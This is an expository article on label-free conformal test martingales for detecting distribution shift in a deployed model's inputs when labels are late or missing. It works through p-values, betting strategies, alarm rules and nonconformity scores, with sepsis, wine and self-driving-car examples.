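# Label-free conformal testing of input streams when labels arrive late or never

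## What does it mean to test a stream for change before its labels arrive?

Label-free conformal testing is a statistical method for checking, while a predictive model is in use, whether its inputs have changed since some earlier period. It doesn't need the outcomes that the model tries to predict. The method scores how unusual each input is, ranks that score against those of earlier inputs, and places imaginary bets that the ranks will not be evenly spread. Large winnings are evidence that the inputs have changed. The method grew out of conformal prediction, a family of techniques for attaching guarantees to the output of any predictive model. In the usual notation, X is the input, such as a patient's record, and Y is the outcome, also called the label.

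Testing a stream without labels is useful when labels arrive late, as they do in predicting sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment. One scored patients in the emergency department and on the wards for their risk of developing sepsis within 6 to 12 hours. It produced the score immediately from vital signs, laboratory values, orders and notes, but the label, a clinical diagnosis of sepsis, typically came 3 to 14 days later. The system made about 410,000 predictions over the period, or some 560 to 750 a day, so at any moment roughly 1,700 to 10,500 predictions had no label yet.

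Meanwhile the model's performance declined, though nobody had changed the model. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, fell from 0.80 before deployment to 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close to the average, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69. The hospital could only learn both figures late, because calculating them requires labels.

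Two weeks is short compared with the wait in other fields. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) puts the wait for confirmed card fraud at one to six months, because of investigations, customer disputes and chargeback periods. Lenders wait longer still. VantageScore's *RiskRatio*, a tool for checking credit scores against actual defaults, tracks accounts over 6, 12 and 24 months. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how such waits affect a label-dependent alarm that goes off when a model's precision drops by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the model began to degrade, but with labels a month late, it never went off within the simulation's 20 steps. This result follows almost directly from the setup, since a month was 18 of those steps, but the same reasoning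 applies in a hospital or a bank.

### Late labels, missing labels and no labels

*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines label delay as the time between an input becoming available and its label becoming available. A label that never comes has infinite delay. The survey sorts streams by whether labels come immediately or late and whether they come for all inputs or only some. It notes that researchers had hardly explored streams whose labels are both late and incomplete.

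In the simplest case, every label arrives after the same delay. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, use this model for the transaction system of the bank BGL BNP Paribas, where a label typically takes 10 days, or 5,293 transactions on average. (A retrained model then needs another 28 days of checks before it goes live.) With a fixed delay, the labelled data are a complete but delayed copy of the stream. Real delays vary from case to case, so the most recent labelled frauds are not a fair sample of recent frauds. For example, a fraud that the cardholder reports the next morning gets its label sooner than one that surfaces in a chargeback.

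In other deployments, the decision itself determines who gets a label. Researchers call these selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge knows every defendant's criminal history, but only defendants released before trial can show whether they reoffend. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications to the lending platform LendingClub from 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. Nobody will ever know how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so about 86% of the inputs will never have a label. In medicine, the same problem is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when only patients whom a doctor selects for a reference test get a definite diagnosis. Accuracy among the tested patients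 can then be a poor guide to accuracy among all patients.

Finally, some streams have labels only at the start, because a team trains and validates the model on a labelled dataset, deploys it, and then stops collecting outcomes. Labels can also keep arriving but no longer mean what they did. Kopanitsa points out that a warning score that triggers early treatment may prevent the outcome that would have counted as a correct prediction.

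Most of these problems don't affect inputs, because the model needs an input to make a prediction. But inputs are not always comparable. The LendingClub files record a credit score for rejected applicants and the midpoint of a score interval for accepted ones, so a test comparing the two groups could find a difference that comes from how the scores were recorded.

### Four ways for a distribution to change

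A change in the stream is a change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), the probabilities of all combinations of input and label. This distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y given X) = P(Y) · P(X given Y)

The first form combines how common each kind of input is with how likely each label is for that input. The second combines how common each label is with what inputs with that label look like. Both are equally correct, but the first is more natural where inputs cause labels. In credit scoring, for example, a borrower's behaviour determines whether they become a good or bad payer, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). The second suits problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

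Each of the four factors can change, which gives four kinds of shift. The first two examples in the table follow the sepsis illustration in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025). The last two come from *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020), in which a model has to tell colds, flu and Covid-19 apart by their symptoms.

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
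| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A hospital's patients become younger; the risk of sepsis at each age is as before |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X), in the pure case | A new microbial strain hits children hard; the ages of the patients are as before |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Flu becomes more common in an epidemic; its symptoms are as before |
| Class-conditional shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y), in the pure case | A new variant of Covid-19 brings different symptoms; its frequency is as before |

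The rows overlap because they describe the same joint distribution, factored in two ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that every patient has either flu or a cold, that 80% of flu patients and 10% of cold patients have a fever, and that flu rises from 10% of cases to 50%. This is a pure label shift, but it changes both terms of the first factorization. The share of patients with a fever rises from 17% to 45%, so P(X) changes, and the probability that a feverish patient has flu rises from 47% to 89%, so P(Y given X) changes too. Simonetto and colleagues say that both terms change together in many real applications.

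The flu epidemic contains a concept shift under Prinster and colleagues' definition, a change in P(Y given X), but not under Vovk's, a change in P(X given Y) (the last row of the table). Other authors use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift, among other names listed by González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. They call the terminology "still somewhat confusing", although Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) had tried to unify it in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Two papers on concept shift may therefore be about different kinds of change, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing results.

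X also needs care because a monitor receives only the recorded input. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If a database join fails and fills some activity counts with zeros, the recorded inputs shift although no customer behaves differently. The relation between recorded activity and leaving also shifts, because many of the recorded zeros belong to active listeners. A fault in the data pipeline can therefore look like a covariate shift and a concept shift together.

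### From a strange input to a p-value

To say that the inputs have changed, one needs a precise idea of their not having changed. Conformal methods use exchangeability: every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Formally, for any number n of inputs, any sets E₁, …, Eₙ of possible values and any permutation π of the indices,

P(X₁ ∈ E₁, …, Xₙ ∈ Eₙ) = P(X_π(1) ∈ E₁, …, X_π(n) ∈ Eₙ).

Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition and are the main example. The condition also covers some dependent draws, such as cards dealt from a shuffled deck, which are exchangeable even though an ace on the table makes another ace less likely. The definition does not require the distribution to be normal or to have any other known form.

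The test also needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher for stranger observations. The common textbook choice is the size of the model's error, |y − prediction|, but this can't be computed without the label y. A label-free score has to come from the input x alone. It could be the distance from a new patient's measurements to those of the nearest patient in the training data, or a measure of how unsure a classifier is about the input, as Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) suggest in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*. The simplest safe approach is to fix the scoring rule in advance on separate data. If the rule were tuned on the same earlier inputs that later serve for comparison, those inputs would look less strange than new ones just because the rule was fitted to them.

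A distance of 2.2 means little in itself, so the method ranks it. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the scores of the reference set, the earlier inputs, and vₙ₊₁ the score of the new one. The conformal p-value is

p = ( #{i : vᵢ > vₙ₊₁} + u · #{i : vᵢ = vₙ₊₁} ) / (n + 1),

where # counts the indices from 1 to n + 1 that meet the condition, and u is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, that breaks ties. The new score is always tied with itself, so the second count is at least 1. A small p-value marks a strange input. (Vovk works with conformity scores, for which low means strange, so his formula counts the smaller scores instead.)

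Take nine reference patients whose distances are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0, and a new patient at distance 2.2. Among the ten scores one is larger, the 3.0. Two are equal to the new score, namely the reference patient at 2.2 and the new patient. If the random number comes out as u = 0.35, then

p = (1 + 0.35 × 2) / 10 = 0.17.

If the new patient had been at distance 4.1, or at 400, no score would have been larger and only the patient's own would have been equal, giving p = u/10, which is between 0 and 0.1. The ranking does not reflect how far out the patient is. With nine references, a single input can at most rank as the strangest of ten, so strong evidence has to come from many inputs together.

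The p-value loses detail about the input, but it comes with a guarantee. If all ten patients are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold each of the ten ranks, and the random number spreads p evenly within each tenth. So p is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the inputs and however poor the score. A bad score makes a change harder to detect, but it does not cause false alarms. When each input joins the reference set after its turn, the successive p-values are also independent of one another. With a fixed reference set they are not independent, because nine patients who happen to be unusually typical will make every later patient look a bit strange. Liu and colleagues add a correction to their bets for this reason.

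### Capital as evidence

Checking the p-values separately each day would eventually produce false alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats monitoring as a comparison of data from before and after deployment, with an alarm when a test statistic passes a critical value. This works for one comparison at the 1% level. But running a new 1% test every day for a year on independent batches gives a 97% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the data never change.

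Betting avoids this. A bettor starts with capital 1 and, before each p-value appears, stakes some of it on where the value will fall, at odds that would be fair if p-values were independent and uniform. Fair means that the expected capital after the bet equals the capital before it:

E[Sₜ given the past] = Sₜ₋₁, with S₀ = 1 and Sₜ never negative.

A process of this kind is called a test martingale, or a conformal martingale when the bets are on conformal p-values. If nothing has changed, no strategy can make the capital grow in expectation. If strange inputs have become more common, small p-values appear too often, and a bettor who has bet on small values makes money. Some ways of choosing the stakes work better than others, but the bets are fair however the stakes are chosen.

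How rich can a lucky bettor get? Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, gives the limit. Under the null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed,

P(Sₜ ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

With α = 0.01, the alarm threshold is 100. If the bets are fair, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%, however long the stream runs. To prove this, suppose the bettor starts with capital 1 and stops on first reaching 100. The bets are still fair, so the expected capital is still 1. If the bettor reaches 100 with probability q, the expected capital is at least 100q, because capital is never negative. Hence 100q ≤ 1, so q is at most 1%.

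Suppose the bettor stakes everything, each time, on the next p-value being below one half, and so either doubles the capital or loses it all. Reaching 100 from a starting capital of 1 takes seven wins in a row, which bring 128. If the stream has not changed, the chance of that is 1 in 128, or 0.8%, just inside the bound. Practical bettors stake much less at a time, because under this strategy one ordinary patient can wipe out the capital and end the monitoring for good.

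The 1% applies to the monitor when nothing is wrong. The probability that a given alarm is false is different because it also depends on how often real changes occur and how well the bets detect them.

### The hypothesis under test

The label-free test can refute the hypothesis that the inputs in the reference set and the stream, taken together, are exchangeable. With labels, one can test the stronger hypothesis that the pairs (X, Y) are exchangeable. This implies that the inputs are exchangeable, because Vovk defines exchangeability of pairs in terms of the probability that each pair falls in a given set. If the sets restrict only the input and allow any label, the definition reduces to exchangeability of the inputs.

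Exchangeable inputs do not guarantee exchangeable pairs of inputs and labels. Suppose each of a thousand patients is independently old or young with probability one half, and that 10% of the old patients among the first 500 develop sepsis, compared with 30% among the next 500. The inputs are exchangeable throughout but the pairs are not, and a bettor who knows only the ages cannot expect to gain capital. An alarm from the inputs is therefore evidence against both hypotheses, but without an alarm the pairs may or may not be exchangeable.

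Exchangeability can also fail when no distribution has changed. Vovk gives the example of a handwritten letter in English, where "q" is almost always followed by "u", so the order of the characters matters even though the handwriting is steady. In Kopanitsa's study, the 410,000 sepsis predictions covered about 26,000 patients, or about 16 predictions each, and successive readings from one patient tend to be more alike than readings from different patients. The null hypothesis is therefore false from the first day, and the 1% bound no longer applies. Using only the first reading of each admission would remove much of the dependence but make the stream far shorter.

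## How is a stream of inputs turned into evidence of a shift?

In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues tested the standard procedure on a model that predicts a wine's quality from chemical measurements. They trained the model on white wines and then gave it red wines. One version of their test ignored the quality ratings, which are the labels, and worked as follows.

1. Fit the score on training inputs. Here these were 1,000 white wines, and the score of any other wine was its distance from the nearest of them. The scoring rule then stays fixed.
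2. Score the calibration inputs, a further 1,000 white wines that played no part in step 1. Their scores start the reference set.
3. Score the next input in the stream.
4. Rank its score among all scores so far, including its own, to get a conformal p-value.
5. Multiply the capital by the payoff of a bet placed before the p-value was known.
6. Raise an alarm if the capital has reached the threshold. Otherwise add the new score to the reference set and return to step 3.

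Over 1,000 repetitions with new random samples, the capital passed 100 after a median of 29 red wines.

Fixing the scoring rule in step 1 mainly saves computing time. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, introduced this because earlier versions recomputed every score whenever an input arrived. Recomputing is still an option. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) scores each input by its distance to the nearest other input seen so far, so all the scores can change with each arrival. Step 6 has a drawback, because shifted inputs in the reference set gradually make later ones look normal, so Liu and colleagues keep the set fixed.

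### Why the p-values are uniform and independent

Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent, even though every input stays in the reference set and affects all later ranks. The easiest way to see this is to go through the stream backwards.

*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains exchangeability with a bag of tiles. Someone writes each observation on a tile, puts the tiles in a bag and shakes it, so we know the values but not their order. Since exchangeability makes all orders equally likely, we can model the stream backwards by drawing tiles at random. The first tile drawn is the last observation, the next is the one before it, and so on.

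Suppose the bag holds four distances, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.2. The fourth input's distance is equally likely to be any of them, so each of its four possible ranks has probability 1/4. Say it was 1.3, the second largest. Three distances remain, and we have learned nothing about the order in which they arrived. The third input's distance is equally likely to be any of the three, so each of its possible ranks has probability 1/3, whichever distance the fourth input had. The same reasoning applies to the second input and the first.

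Counting also shows that the ranks are independent. If the distances arrived in the order 0.9, 2.2, 0.4, 1.3, then their ranks on arrival, counted from the largest, were 1 of 1, 1 of 2, 3 of 3 and 2 of 4. There are 24 possible orders and 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible lists of ranks. No two orders give the same list, because one can rebuild the order from the ranks, starting with the last. So if all orders are equally likely, every list has probability 1/24. This equals 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4, the product of the probabilities of the separate ranks, as independence requires.

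The random number u evens out the steps between ranks, so the p-values are uniform as well as independent. Vovk explains this by treating the data as generated in two steps, first the unordered collection and then a random order. The second step alone makes the p-values uniform, so the distribution the collection came from doesn't matter.

The argument also works without labels, because it only needs a score for each observation. The score may use the input and the label or the input alone, as long as it does not depend on the observation's place in the stream.

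Some software details can break the guarantee. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) warns against several anomaly detectors, among them COPOD and ECOD, whose scores do not come from a fixed function after training. Leaving out the random number u can also break the guarantee, because the p-value then takes the values 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, which average slightly more than one half, so a bet on large p-values is no longer fair. If a bettor multiplies the capital by 1 + (p − 0.5) at each step while the reference set grows from 1,000 to 4,000 scores, the expected capital doubles even though the inputs have not shifted. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the test without u and therefore allows only bets whose payoff never rises with p. Under the null hypothesis, such bets can lose money on average but cannot gain it.

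Exchangeability can also fail without a shift, for example because an emergency department sees different patients at night than in the morning. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding inputs in randomly shuffled batches. Shuffling each day's patients removes the pattern within the day, but the test then has to wait until the day is over.

### Power bets and linear bets

A betting function f gives the factor by which the capital changes for each possible p-value. It must never be negative, and its average over the interval from 0 to 1 must be 1:

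∫₀¹ f(p) dp = 1.

Since p is uniform under the null hypothesis, the expected factor is then 1 and the bet is fair. The capital after n inputs is the product f₁(p₁) · f₂(p₂) · … · fₙ(pₙ). The bettor may use all earlier p-values to choose each function.

*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) shows that if the p-values have density ρ after the shift, the logarithm of the capital grows fastest on average when the betting function f equals ρ. The average growth per input is then ∫ρ(p) log ρ(p) dp, which is zero if the p-values are still uniform and positive otherwise. In practice ρ is unknown, and the standard betting functions are guesses at its shape.

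The power bet is a guess that small p-values will become more common:

f(p) = εp^(ε−1), with 0 < ε ≤ 1.

At ε = 1 the factor is always 1, so the capital never changes. At ε = 0.5 the bet multiplies the capital by 5 when p = 0.01 and by 1.58 when p = 0.1, breaks even at p = 0.25, and halves the capital at p = 1. A smaller ε gives a larger factor for extremely strange inputs but a smaller one for moderately strange inputs. With ε = 0.1, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 6.3, but a p-value of 0.1 reduces it by a fifth.

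The product of these bets is called the power martingale. Its value after n inputs depends on the p-values only through L, the sum of −ln pᵢ:

εⁿ · e^((1−ε)L).

The best ε in hindsight is n/L if L is greater than n, its expected value under the null hypothesis. Because nobody knows L in advance, one can spread the initial capital evenly over all values of ε and add up the results, which gives the mixture

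∫₀¹ (∏ εpᵢ^(ε−1)) dε.

For ten p-values of 0.1 in a row, the best ε is 0.43, which would have turned a starting capital of 1 into 108. The mixture reaches 38 without a guess at ε. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe both bets for monitoring the inputs of simulated self-driving cars. They point out that capital grows under these bets only when many p-values are small.

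A shift can also make p-values too large, when the new inputs are suspiciously ordinary. Vovk found something like this in the records of 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company. The p-values were more often large than small, so he bet according to a histogram of the earlier ones. The capital ended at 100.5, compared with 0.008 when he shuffled the records. (His score treated one column, disciplinary failure, as a label, so this was not a label-free test.)

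The linear bet can go in either direction:

f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5).

A negative ε is a bet on small p-values, and a positive ε is a bet on large ones. With ε = −1 or 1, the factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so a single input can at most halve the capital. But very strange inputs also increase the capital less than under the power bet. A p-value of 0.001 multiplies it by 1.5 with ε = −1, but by almost 16 under the power bet with ε = 0.5.

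### The Simple Jumper

The Simple Jumper, which Vovk and colleagues used for the wines, divides the capital among three accounts. One bets on small p-values (ε = −1), one doesn't bet (ε = 0), and one bets on large p-values (ε = 1). Before each bet, every account gives up a fraction J of its money, and the three share the proceeds equally. The authors set J = 0.01. In full:

```
C₋₁ = C₀ = C₁ = 1/3,  C = 1
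for each new p-value p:
    for ε = −1, 0, 1:   C_ε ← (1 − J)·C_ε + (J/3)·C
    for ε = −1, 0, 1:   C_ε ← C_ε·(1 + ε(p − 0.5))
    C ← C₋₁ + C₀ + C₁
```

C is the total capital, which the monitor compares with the threshold. The sharing step moves capital between accounts without changing the total, and each bet is fair, so the total is a test martingale.

Suppose the first five patients in a stream are ordinary and have p-values of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. Then a fault in the data pipeline starts replacing laboratory values with the training average. Every patient now looks typical, so most earlier scores are larger than the new ones, which makes the new p-values 0.9.

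| Input | p-value | Bets on small p | No bet | Bets on large p | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 6 (first after the fault) | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
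| 10 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.86 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 7.84 | 8.24 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 40.79 | 41.54 |
| 22 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 78.89 | 80.05 |
| 23 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 1.22 | 109.72 | 111.21 |

The bettor loses about a tenth of the capital over the five ordinary patients. After the fault, the account that bets on large p-values grows by a factor of 1.4 per patient, apart from what it shares with the other accounts, and the total passes 100 at the 18th affected patient. The Simple Jumper would also have needed 18 patients if the fault had been there from the start. A third of the initial capital, growing by a factor of 1.4 per patient, would reach 102 after 17 patients, but sharing slows this growth slightly.

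Sharing keeps the losing account from shrinking to almost nothing, in case the p-values later move to the other side. By input 22, the account that bets on small p-values holds 0.20. Without sharing, it would hold about 0.00005 and take a long time to recover.

If the strange inputs had p-values of 0.1 instead, the capital would grow just as fast, with the outer two accounts swapped. The Simple Jumper therefore works whether strange inputs get high or low p-values, which is useful because authors differ on this. Vovk and colleagues, for example, give a wine far from the training wines a p-value near 1. A power bet works only if strange inputs get small p-values. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.9 almost halves the capital. Anyone who takes the p-values from one package and the bets from another should first check that both use the same convention.

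Linear bets can fail to detect a shift that pushes the p-values towards the middle. *Conformal Test Martingales*, part of the documentation of crepes, a Python package for conformal prediction, gives an example. Partway through a stream of 2,000 artificial scores, the standard deviation drops from 1 to about 0.26 while the mean hardly moves. The new scores cluster in the middle of the old ones, where a linear bet gains almost nothing. The Simple Jumper never reached 100 with linear bets. It reached 100 at the 875th score with step functions, which multiply the capital by one factor for p-values up to some cut-off and by another factor above it.

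### Three alarm rules

The simplest rule, which Vovk and colleagues call the Ville procedure, raises an alarm when the capital Sₙ reaches a threshold c. Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1/c.

The rule works best early in the stream, because the capital tends to shrink while nothing changes and then has to recover before it can reach c. Two older methods from quality control get around this by looking at how much the capital has grown since some earlier moment i. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") takes the best such moment, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since all of them:

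- CUSUM raises an alarm when γₙ = max(Sₙ/Sᵢ) ≥ c, with the maximum over i = 0, …, n − 1.
- Shiryaev–Roberts raises an alarm when ψₙ = Σ(Sₙ/Sᵢ) ≥ c, with the sum over the same i.

Both require that the capital never be zero, which holds for the Simple Jumper. A monitor does not need to store the whole history, because each statistic follows from its previous value, starting from γ₀ = ψ₀ = 0:

γₙ = (Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁) · max(γₙ₋₁, 1)

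ψₙ = (Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁) · (ψₙ₋₁ + 1)

These formulas also avoid the errors that arise when the capital becomes too small for a computer to represent. Vovk and colleagues got such an error shortly before the 200,000th input when they computed ψ directly from its definition.

The new rules have a weaker guarantee: under the null hypothesis, the average time until a false alarm is at least c inputs. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic ψ is like the value of a portfolio in which someone invests one more unit before every input. The bets are fair, so on average the portfolio is worth what the investor has put in, which is one unit per input. If the investor stops at the alarm, the average number of inputs until then therefore equals the average value of the portfolio at that point, which is at least c. CUSUM has the same guarantee because it takes the maximum of the positive numbers that Shiryaev–Roberts adds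 up, so it is never larger and never raises its alarm earlier. Vovk also proves that when either rule restarts after each alarm, false alarms occur on at most 1/c of all inputs in the long run.

The difference matters a lot when choosing the threshold c. A threshold of 100 gives the 1% bound under the Ville procedure, but under Shiryaev–Roberts it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 inputs. The sepsis model in Kopanitsa's study makes 560 to 750 predictions a day, so 100 inputs would arrive in three to four hours, and the guarantee holds only if the inputs are exchangeable. A threshold of one million would raise the guaranteed average to at least 3.7 to 4.9 years. In the stream with the pipeline fault, Shiryaev–Roberts reaches 100 at the 11th affected patient and the other two rules reach it at the 18th. This is no reason to prefer Shiryaev–Roberts, because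 the same threshold gives much weaker protection against false alarms.

Many false alarms can also come much earlier than the average. Vovk and colleagues simulated Shiryaev–Roberts 100,000 times with a threshold of one million and no shift. The false alarm came after 1.125 million inputs on average, but in a quarter of the runs it came within about 320,000. For a limited period, though, the portfolio argument bounds the probability of a false alarm. If the investor stops at the alarm or after n inputs, whichever comes first, the average value is at most n, so the probability of a false alarm within n inputs is at most n/c. With c at one million, that is at most 1% for the first 10,000 inputs.

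Simulation can give a tighter threshold, and it requires no real data because p-values are uniform under the null hypothesis whatever the distribution of the inputs. For CUSUM with the Simple Jumper, Vovk and colleagues found that a threshold of 400,000 produced a false alarm within a million inputs in 0.82% of 100,000 simulated streams.

They also compared the three rules on the wines, with thresholds of 100 for Ville, 10,000 for CUSUM and one million for Shiryaev–Roberts. The median delays were 29, 29 and 27 red wines, so the choice of rule hardly mattered for a shift this large after only 1,000 calibration wines.

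Volkhonskiy and colleagues call the two kinds of guarantee a probability restriction and a rate restriction. A probability restriction suits a monitor whose alarm triggers a disruptive action, such as taking a model out of service. If an alarm only prompts someone to look at the data, occasional false alarms are tolerable, and a rate restriction may be enough.

### Software

Several Python packages implement these bets, but not all accept inputs without labels. One that does is nonconform, by Hennhöfer and colleagues, which wraps an anomaly detector and computes p-values from the inputs alone. It offers the power martingale, a mixture and the Simple Jumper, with all three alarm rules. Its standard p-values are not independent, because they compare every input with the same fixed calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues say that Ville's bound requires more than this kind of p-value provides,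 and they call their own example with such p-values illustrative.

crepes has a function, `semi_online_p_values`, that ranks each score in a list among those before it. The list can contain any scores, so labels are unnecessary, and the resulting p-values fit the backward argument. The package's Simple Jumper uses J = 0.01 by default. Its other route to p-values, through a fitted regression model, does require the true outcomes.

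MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* is written for labelled data, and its normal `update` call takes both X and y. The example also passes precomputed p-values directly to the Simple Jumper, so a user who separately computed p-values without labels could run a label-free test. online_cp could be used the same way, because its betting classes accept any p-value, although the p-values in its example are computed from an input and its label.

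## How should an input be scored when its label is unknown?

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, so the choice of score affects only whether a test detects a shift and how soon, but scores differ greatly in both. Most label-free scores use the distance to known inputs, an estimated density, a network's error in reconstructing the input, the distance to the centre of a learned region, or the monitored model's uncertainty.

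### Distance to known inputs

The nearest-distance score, which Vovk and colleagues used for the wines, is the smallest distance between x and any of the training inputs t₁, …, tₘ:

s(x) = min d(x, tⱼ), with the minimum over j = 1, …, m.

One odd training input can make everything near it look ordinary. If the training data contain a patient with a mistyped weight, a later patient with the same typing error gets a low score. The k-nearest-neighbour score depends less on single records, because it averages over the k nearest training inputs:

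s(x) = (d₁(x) + … + d_k(x)) / k,

where d₁(x) is the distance to the nearest training input, d₂(x) the distance to the second nearest, and so on. If k is 20, however, patients with a disease that occurs only five times in the training data will look strange, although the disease is not new.

Both scores require keeping the whole training set in memory and comparing every new input with all of it. This is easy for 1,000 wines, but Cai and Koutsoukos considered it infeasible for self-driving cars, where each input is a camera image.

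Distances also depend on units. If a hospital records age in years and blood lactate in millimoles per litre, an age difference of 20 counts as much as a lactate difference of 20, although a rise in lactate from 1 to 4 is already a warning sign. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units but gives all measurements equal weight, so a shift in just one can be hard to detect. With 200 independent, normally distributed measurements, the squared distance between two random patients averages 400 and typically varies by about 40. A shift of three standard deviations in one measurement adds only 9 on average.

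### How fast the wine test was

The wine experiment compared the nearest-distance score with scores that use the quality rating y and a model's prediction ŷ. For 1,000 simulations, the table shows how many red wines the test needed before the capital reached 100.

| Score | Needs the rating? | Median delay | Middle half of the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance | No | 29 | 26 to 32 |
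| y − ŷ, neural network | Yes | 55 | 44 to 72 |
| y − ŷ, random forest | Yes | 70 | 56 to 87 |
| Size of y − ŷ, neural network | Yes | 88 | 62 to 143 |
| y − ŷ, support vector regression | Yes | 156 | 100 to 294 |
| Size of y − ŷ, support vector regression | Yes | 720 | 300 to never |

The label-free score needed about half as many wines as the best label-using score. The delays are measured in wines, not days, so they leave out the time the label-using tests would also spend waiting for ratings.

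The change from white to red wine is a very large covariate shift, though. In Vovk and colleagues' simulations, the Simple Jumper's capital typically falls to about 0.02 over 1,000 observations without a shift. From there it would need roughly 25 red wines to reach 100, even if every red wine were farther from the training wines than every white one. The median of 29 is close to this minimum. By a rough calculation, the average red wine was farther from the training wines than about nine in ten white wines. Few changes in hospital or bank data will be this obvious, and the experiment does not show which score would work best on a subtle one.

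The neural network's predictions worsened most after the change of colour, and they also gave the fastest alarm of the scores that use labels. This makes sense because those scores respond to a model's errors, while the nearest distance responds only to the chemistry. Researchers still use the dataset for tests with labels. For example, *Betting on Moments* (2026) divides a wine's distance to the nearest wine with the same rating by its distance to the nearest wine with a different rating.

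### Estimated density

Another approach is to estimate how common inputs like x were in the training data and call rare ones strange:

s(x) = −log p̂(x).

A kernel density estimate places a small bump K, such as a bell curve, on every training input and adds up the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1 / (m·hᵈ)) · Σ K((x − tⱼ)/h),

where d is the number of measurements and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bumps. This costs about as much as finding the nearest neighbours, since the sum covers all training inputs. It also needs far more data as d grows. If we divide the range of each of ten measurements into ten intervals, we get ten billion cells, and almost all of them will be empty. A neural network can learn the density instead, which takes longer to train but does not require the training data afterwards.

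A record can also be strange where the density is high. Suppose a record has 100 independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where all of them are average, but almost no patient is near that point, because the typical distance from it is about 10. If a pipeline fault replaces every value with the training average, the faulty records get the lowest possible strangeness score, and a test that only bets on small p-values misses them.

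Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Replacing lactate with its logarithm can change which of two patients has the lower density.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. The score is the squared difference between the input x and the reconstruction x̂:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

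A network trained to rebuild ordinary inputs should rebuild strange ones less accurately. After training, the monitor only has to run the network and no longer needs the training inputs. Cai and Koutsoukos used a variational autoencoder, which samples each image's code at random and can therefore produce many different reconstructions of the same image.

Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that this score treats all pixels equally. If the autoencoder reconstructs fine detail poorly, a detailed image gets a high score even when the detail has no effect on the prediction. Similarly, in the 2020 study, the evidence for a shift rose briefly during an ordinary drive when the car passed a speed limit sign that the autoencoder could not reconstruct accurately.

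Their remedy is to weight each pixel's squared error by its relevance r to the prediction:

s(x) = average over all pixels of r · (x − x̂)².

Layer-wise relevance propagation computes the relevance by working backwards through the network from the prediction to the pixels that contributed to it. This needs no labels, but it makes the score depend on the prediction network. If a strange image leads that network to rely on the wrong pixels, the score also weights the wrong pixels.

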